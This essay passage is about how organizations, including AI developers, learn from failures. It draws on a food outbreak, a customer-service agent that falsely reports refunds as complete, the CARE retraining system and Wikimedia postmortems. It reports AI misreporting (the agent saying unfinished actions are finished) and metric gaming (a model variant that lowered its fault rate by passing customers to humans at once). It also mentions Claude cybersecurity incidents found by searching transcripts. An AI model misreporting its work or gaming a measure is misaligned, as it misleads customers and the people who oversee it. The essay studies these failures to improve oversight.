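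Published cases overrepresent the mistakes that developers caught, because a company can't write a postmortem about an error it hasn't noticed. They probably also overrepresent misread failures compared with misread successes. Suppose developers misread 100 failures and 100 apparent successes. Users keep complaining when a failure continues but rarely complain about an apparent success, so the developers eventually discover 60 of the misread failures and only five of the misread successes. If they published all 65, misread failures would make up 92% of the public record but only half of the mistakes. Superstitious learning from success would look rare even if it was as common as misreading failure.

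Companies also decide what to publish. Fortune reported that when critics questioned Anthropic's openness about Claude Code, the company replied that it had documented the technical causes "in full". The postmortem is detailed, but it doesn't name the test that showed the 3% drop, so readers have to take that result on trust. Companies also have more reason to publish once they have an explanation and a fix, so published accounts make developers look better at diagnosis than they are.

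The hacking incidents show how much the record of failures can depend on how developers search for them. Anthropic found the first three by using AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models. In it they found a fourth incident, which dated from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

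## What reconnects actions, outcomes and lessons

Each break in the learning cycle needs its own repair. Better evidence does little for a company that already knows about a fault but has nobody working on it. Assigning someone to the fault won't help if the company has misread the cause, because that person will only fix the wrong thing sooner.

| Break | Repairs | Main cost | Where they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
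| Role-constrained learning | Confidential reporting that is open to everyone | Staff to read the reports | People report only what they notice |
| Audience learning | Named owners, power to delay a release, outside review | Slower releases | The owner or reviewer has no authority |
| Superstitious learning | Written predictions, ablation, repeated runs, held-out audits | Computing and staff time | Nobody can rerun the users or the market |
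| Learning under ambiguity | Fuller accounts of single events, several explanations, near-misses, fewer changes at once | Delay while the question stays open | People can agree on a wrong explanation |

### Learning from one event, or none

Some events are too rare or too harmful for organizations to wait for a larger sample. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) explains how they can learn more from a single event by describing it in more detail and considering several interpretations. They can also study events that nearly happened or that they only imagine, which are the samples of "fewer" than one in the title.

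For example, a thin account of the Jack in the Box outbreak would include only the fact that undercooked hamburgers made people ill. A fuller one would include the temperatures on old and new grills, the shift leader's fax, the reply from headquarters, and the laboratories that weren't looking for the strain. Each detail suggests something different to change. But they all come from one chain in one winter, so adding more of them wouldn't show how common the same problems were elsewhere.

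Considering several interpretations helps most when they lead to different expectations. If headquarters put texture ahead of safety, its other decisions about food should show the same preference. If the meat supplier was at fault, tests should find contaminated lots even where the cooking was good. People reviewing an event tend to notice whatever fits the explanation they already hold. Ellis (2005) cites this confirmation bias as one reason lessons from the past can be irrelevant, invalid or misleading.

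Near-misses are events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Suppose one patty in 1,000 carries the bacterium, one in 50 comes off the grill too cool, and only a patty with both faults can make someone ill. Among 10,000 patties, a restaurant should expect about 200 cool ones and an 18% chance that at least one of those carries the bacterium. A manager who counts cool patties will therefore probably learn that some are undercooked long before anyone falls ill.

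*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organizations find near-misses harder to learn from than obvious failures. One reason is that a near-miss supports two opposite lessons. Researchers who compared near-collisions at American airports asked whether an airport with more of them is more dangerous or just better at handling aircraft close together (Claims Journal, *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, 2015). The count can't answer that without some knowledge of how a near-miss turns into an accident. When the hazard is a bacterium, for example, that knowledge includes the temperature at which it dies.

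People construct a hypothetical history by changing one circumstance and working out what would have followed. CDC's investigators did this when they judged that, without the link made in Washington, three other states might never have recognized the outbreak. Their judgment is a good reason to improve detection, even though this outbreak was detected. Of the methods, this one takes the least work and is the least constrained by evidence, since people can imagine whichever history supports the policy they already wanted.

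March and colleagues warn that none of these methods guarantees that people will agree on what an event meant or understand it correctly, let alone perform better. Agreement (reliability) and correctness (validity) can also conflict. A vivid story told at every training session may unite the staff behind a false cause. If the staff keep an open list of explanations instead, it may include the true one but leave them divided. Organizations need some agreement as well as some correctness, because people who disagree about what a policy is for will have trouble carrying it out together.

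### Working through one model failure

AI developers can often save a model, its instructions and the conversation in which it failed, and then rerun the model from the same point, which a bank cannot do with a completed merger.

Suppose a food-delivery company's AI agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. The company has recently installed a new model, told the agent to reassure customers quickly, and changed the refund tool so that it returns "accepted" as soon as it queues a request.

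If the company had made one change at a time, its engineers would have fewer possible causes to consider and less risk of drifting from one random change to the next. But three changes with two weeks of observation each take six weeks. With all three in place, the engineers also have to decide how far back to look for a cause. *From T mazes to Labyrinths* finds a similar tradeoff in its model, where crediting a longer chain of earlier actions speeds up improvement but also produces more false associations.

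The engineers start by saving everything the agent could see and writing down what each explanation predicts. If the new model is to blame, for instance, the old one should make the false claim much less often in the same conversation. Then they run an ablation. They replay the conversation 200 times with each of the eight combinations of old and new model, instruction and tool, or 1,600 times in all. Suppose the two models behave much alike, and the new one makes the false claim at these rates:

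| | Old tool reply | New tool reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Old instruction** | 1% | 6% |
| **New instruction** | 2% | 40% |

Neither the new instruction nor the new tool reply did much harm without the other. Restoring the old instruction would cut the rate from 40% to 6%, and restoring the old tool reply would cut it to 2%, so one engineer could sincerely blame the instruction and another the tool. The engineers decide to correct the tool, because its reply, "accepted", is misleading whatever the agent's instructions are.

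Testing a fix takes many runs because the model chooses its words partly at random. If a fix did nothing and the fault still appeared 40% of the time, a single rerun would look clean 60% of the time, but ten reruns would all look clean only 0.6% of the time. If the fault appeared only 2% of the time, ten reruns would all look clean 82% of the time, and it would take 149 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

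Before they make the tool reply "queued", the engineers write that false claims will fall below 5%, and that anything above 10% will mean they have missed a cause. Writing this takes a few minutes and prevents them from later calling a drop to 25% a success, as people who want a fix to work often do. Writing things down also seems to have helped at the banks Zollo studied, where satisfaction with past mergers did less harm if managers had many written tools.

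Suppose the rate falls to 3%, as predicted. The last step is a held-out audit on conversations about canceled orders and changed addresses, which involve other tools. Suppose the agent still reports unfinished actions as finished 12% of the time in these conversations, the same rate as before the fix. The engineers would have corrected one misleading reply, but the agent would still tend to treat a requested action as a completed one. Anthropic's honeypot training had a similar limit. If the engineers use these conversations to design a broader fix, they will need new ones for the next audit.

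When engineers rerun a model on a past conversation, the customer's next message still answers what the agent originally wrote, and may make no sense after a different reply. The engineers can use a simulated customer, but then their result depends on how realistic the simulation is. They can also give the old and new versions to different customers during the same week. This compares the versions fairly, but it can't show how customers would have behaved if the false refund had never damaged their trust. The result may also change with the season or the country. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* makes this point about randomized trials in general, which avoid misleading comparisons between groups that chose their own treatment but produce results that still depend on the setting in which researchers ran them.

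### A system that may answer "unknown"

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does much of this with live failures. Part of the team works at Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. They wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which handled customer service, with a smaller model of their own that would keep learning from its mistakes.

A model from another company checks for those mistakes, so the model in service never evaluates its own work. The reviewing model's input omits which version produced a conversation and how others rated it. Once the reviewing model confirms a failure, the system determines the cause. It collects the conversation, the instructions, the tool results and any recent changes to them. Where feasible, it then replays the failure, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. Only errors caused by the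 model become training data, and faults in the instructions or tools go to the people who maintain them.

If the system can't isolate a cause, it can record several causes or "unknown", and it holds the case back from training. A system that had to name one cause would sometimes attribute a broken tool's failure to the model and train the model to work around the tool. That workaround could itself become a fault once the tool worked again. Holding cases back also means that the company learns nothing from some real failures for the time being.

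After five rounds of training, the share of the new model's simulated conversations with a confirmed fault had fallen from 6.42% to 1.97%, or from about 36 of the 559 test cases to 11, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Its success rate rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, compared with 96.8% for GPT-5.4. Its customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above, although the final difference could easily be due to chance.

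This is good evidence that the whole process produced a model with fewer confirmed faults, but much weaker evidence that the attribution step helped. To test that step, Jiang and colleagues would have needed to train a second model on every failure, whatever its cause, but their published comparisons cover only different ways of training on the corrected answers. They also don't report how often the system identifies the right cause. Engineers changed the software around the model between versions, which may explain part of the improvement.

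One of their failed experiments shows why a fix should be judged on more than one measure. They trained a version of the model to prefer corrected answers to faulty ones, and its fault rate fell to 1.88%, slightly lower than that of the version they deployed. But it did this by passing customers to a human in its first reply, which left it little opportunity to make a mistake, and it handled only 15.1% of cases successfully.

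### Lessons stored as prohibitions

An organization can diagnose a failure correctly and still adopt a poor routine. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, complain that organizations often turn a failure into one more prohibition. After the false refund, a company might instruct its agent never to say that a refund has gone through. That would stop the false claims, but it would also prevent the agent from confirming real refunds.

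They would prefer to record what the agent needs to find out, in this case whether the refund is complete or still in the queue. Their method, O-I-B-A-R (open, is, but, action, result), compares a case where a rule worked with one where it failed to find the difference. In one of their examples, an agent follows a rule to show empathy before discussing solutions, and infuriates a customer who keeps asking how much the refund will be. The agent misjudged what this customer needed, so "use less empathy" would be the wrong lesson.

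Li and Zhao also distinguish a limit set in the wrong place from a rule that leaves something out. Raising the cooking temperature from 140°F to 155°F changed a limit. But David Theno was also concerned that bare hands might carry the bacterium from raw meat, which no cooking temperature could prevent. A restaurant that responded to every outbreak by raising the temperature would not have learned to address that risk.

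The diagnoses in *CARE* similarly record the decision where the model went wrong and limit the correction to what it could have known then. If a tool's output showed only that a courier hadn't picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the kitchen was still preparing it, the corrected answer can drop that claim but can't add facts that emerged later. Neither paper tests whether lessons stored this way work better than prohibitions. O-I-B-A-R is so far only a proposal, and it relies on somebody who knows the work well enough to find the difference that mattered.

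It also relies on people continuing to report failures. If 100 independent cases reveal no new kind of problem, a company can be 95% confident that the chance of one in the next case is below 3%. This calculation fails if staff have stopped reporting problems, and the company's rules would then look complete only because nobody was reporting failures.

### From a finding to a change

Pope and Sillito (2026) studied what happens after a review at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. They collected 477 reports on software incidents from 2015 to 2024, with 1,362 follow-up actions. About 30% of these actions had no link to a task or a code change, so a reader of the reports couldn't tell whether engineers had carried them out.

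Engineers had completed 72.6% of the 810 tasks that the reports linked to, compared with 61.6% of a sample of other tasks. Much of the gap arose because fewer of the post-incident tasks were duplicates or invalid. The post-incident tasks took longer to finish, with a median of 68 days compared with 29, and a quarter took more than 447 days. These times exclude tasks that were still open. Engineers usually finished the few emergency tasks within a day, but overall they did not finish higher-priority tasks faster.

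Many of these tasks needed more investigation before anyone knew what to change, so slow work isn't necessarily neglect. Pope and Sillito also read 33 tasks that had taken unusually long or changed priority in odd ways. Engineers had lost track of several, sometimes because it was unclear who owned them. The study follows changes only until they enter the code, so some may never have reached the live sites, and nobody knows how many prevented another incident.

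Naming an owner for each finding takes little effort and could reduce the number of forgotten tasks. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study doesn't compare tasks that had clear owners with tasks that didn't. Priority had only a weak effect, so a label by itself may change little. An owner needs time for the work and the right to call on other teams. Without these, naming an owner only gives the company someone to blame. The owner should also check the result, for example by rerunning the saved failure a month later.

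The power to delay a release helps when a concern is too urgent to wait in a backlog. In the *CARE* system, a new version can replace the old one only if it matches or beats it on a combined score, holds up in a live comparison, and has a person's approval. Because the score is combined, a gain in one measure can hide a loss in another. In the last round, the new version passed even though the success rate fell by about one percentage point, while the fault rate fell by two. A person can object to such a loss, but all six versions went into service, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when someone objects.

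Even reviewers who use this power honestly will hold back too many sound versions if they are blamed for bad releases but never for delays. A company can limit this by asking them to name the test that would settle their doubt and the date by which they will run it. It shouldn't ask them to prove that the model is harmful, because that would put the burden of proof back on the person who wants to wait.

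Outside review has a longer record in aviation. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a confidential reporting system that NASA manages and the US regulator, the FAA, pays for. Pilots who report a possible violation get limited protection from penalties, and staff remove the names of people and airlines. The system gives people whose jobs don't include safety analysis a way to pass on what they saw. Because the reports come from the whole country, analysts can also spot patterns that would look like isolated events to one airline.

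The analysts noticed, for instance, that skilled pilots were nearly losing control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. But the analysts could only advise. Their findings didn't reach the right people at the FAA, which took no corrective action until turbulence had contributed to several accidents. A separate program at American Airlines could do more with its reports, because managers, the pilots' union and the FAA all sat on its committee. The program used the reports to rewrite confusing procedures and improve training, though they covered only one airline's problems.

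An outside group that pooled incidents from several AI companies would share the national system's strength and weakness. It would do more good if each company named someone who had to answer the group's findings in writing. This needn't discourage reporting, because a company can name the person responsible for a repair without naming the person who made the mistake or reported it.

### Borrowing lessons from other organizations

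An organization can also get evidence from others that it has stopped collecting for itself. For example, a restaurant that wrongly abandons a kiosk layout after an unlucky month could still see how the layout performs at other restaurants. Simulations by the organization researchers Sanghyun Park and Phanish Puranam suggest that learning from others can correct such self-confirming beliefs.

Suppose the restaurant thinks the layout it dropped is worth 84 points a month, when the true figure is 100, and is now using another worth 90. A second restaurant correctly values the first layout at 100. If the first restaurant moves its estimate halfway toward the second's, to 92, it will try the layout again, and its own results will then tend to raise the estimate further. This can work even if the second restaurant is just as wrong about some other layout, as long as the two weren't unlucky in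 the same way.

Adopting other people's pessimism would do more damage here than adopting their optimism, because mistaken bad impressions last longer than mistaken good ones. But adopting their optimism is also dangerous if a single failed trial could kill someone.

Organizations may not learn from others when they most need to. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* describes research on how railroads learned from train accidents. The railroads relied mainly on their own experience while their results were close to target, and paid more attention to other railroads after unsatisfactory results. A long run of success, when superstitious lessons form most easily, would therefore give managers little reason to look at other organizations' experience.

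Firms can copy one another's superstitions, and copying corrects a belief only if trying the practice would expose the mistake. If every company's cooking time seems safe because contaminated meat is rare, a competitor's cooking time will seem safe too. Copying also makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose a useless training method has a 30% chance of looking good in one company's trial. The chance that it looks good in three independent trials is under 3%. But if only one company runs a trial and two others copy its decision, there is a 30% chance that all three will use the method.

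Before treating a method's popularity as evidence, a company should find out how many of its users ran their own comparison, and whether they ran it on different models. The papers on training rewards that relied on Qwen models alone would fail the second check. AI developers can also share the saved failure and the tests along with the conclusion, so that another company can repeat the work. If that company gets a different answer on its own model, both learn something about how far the lesson applies.
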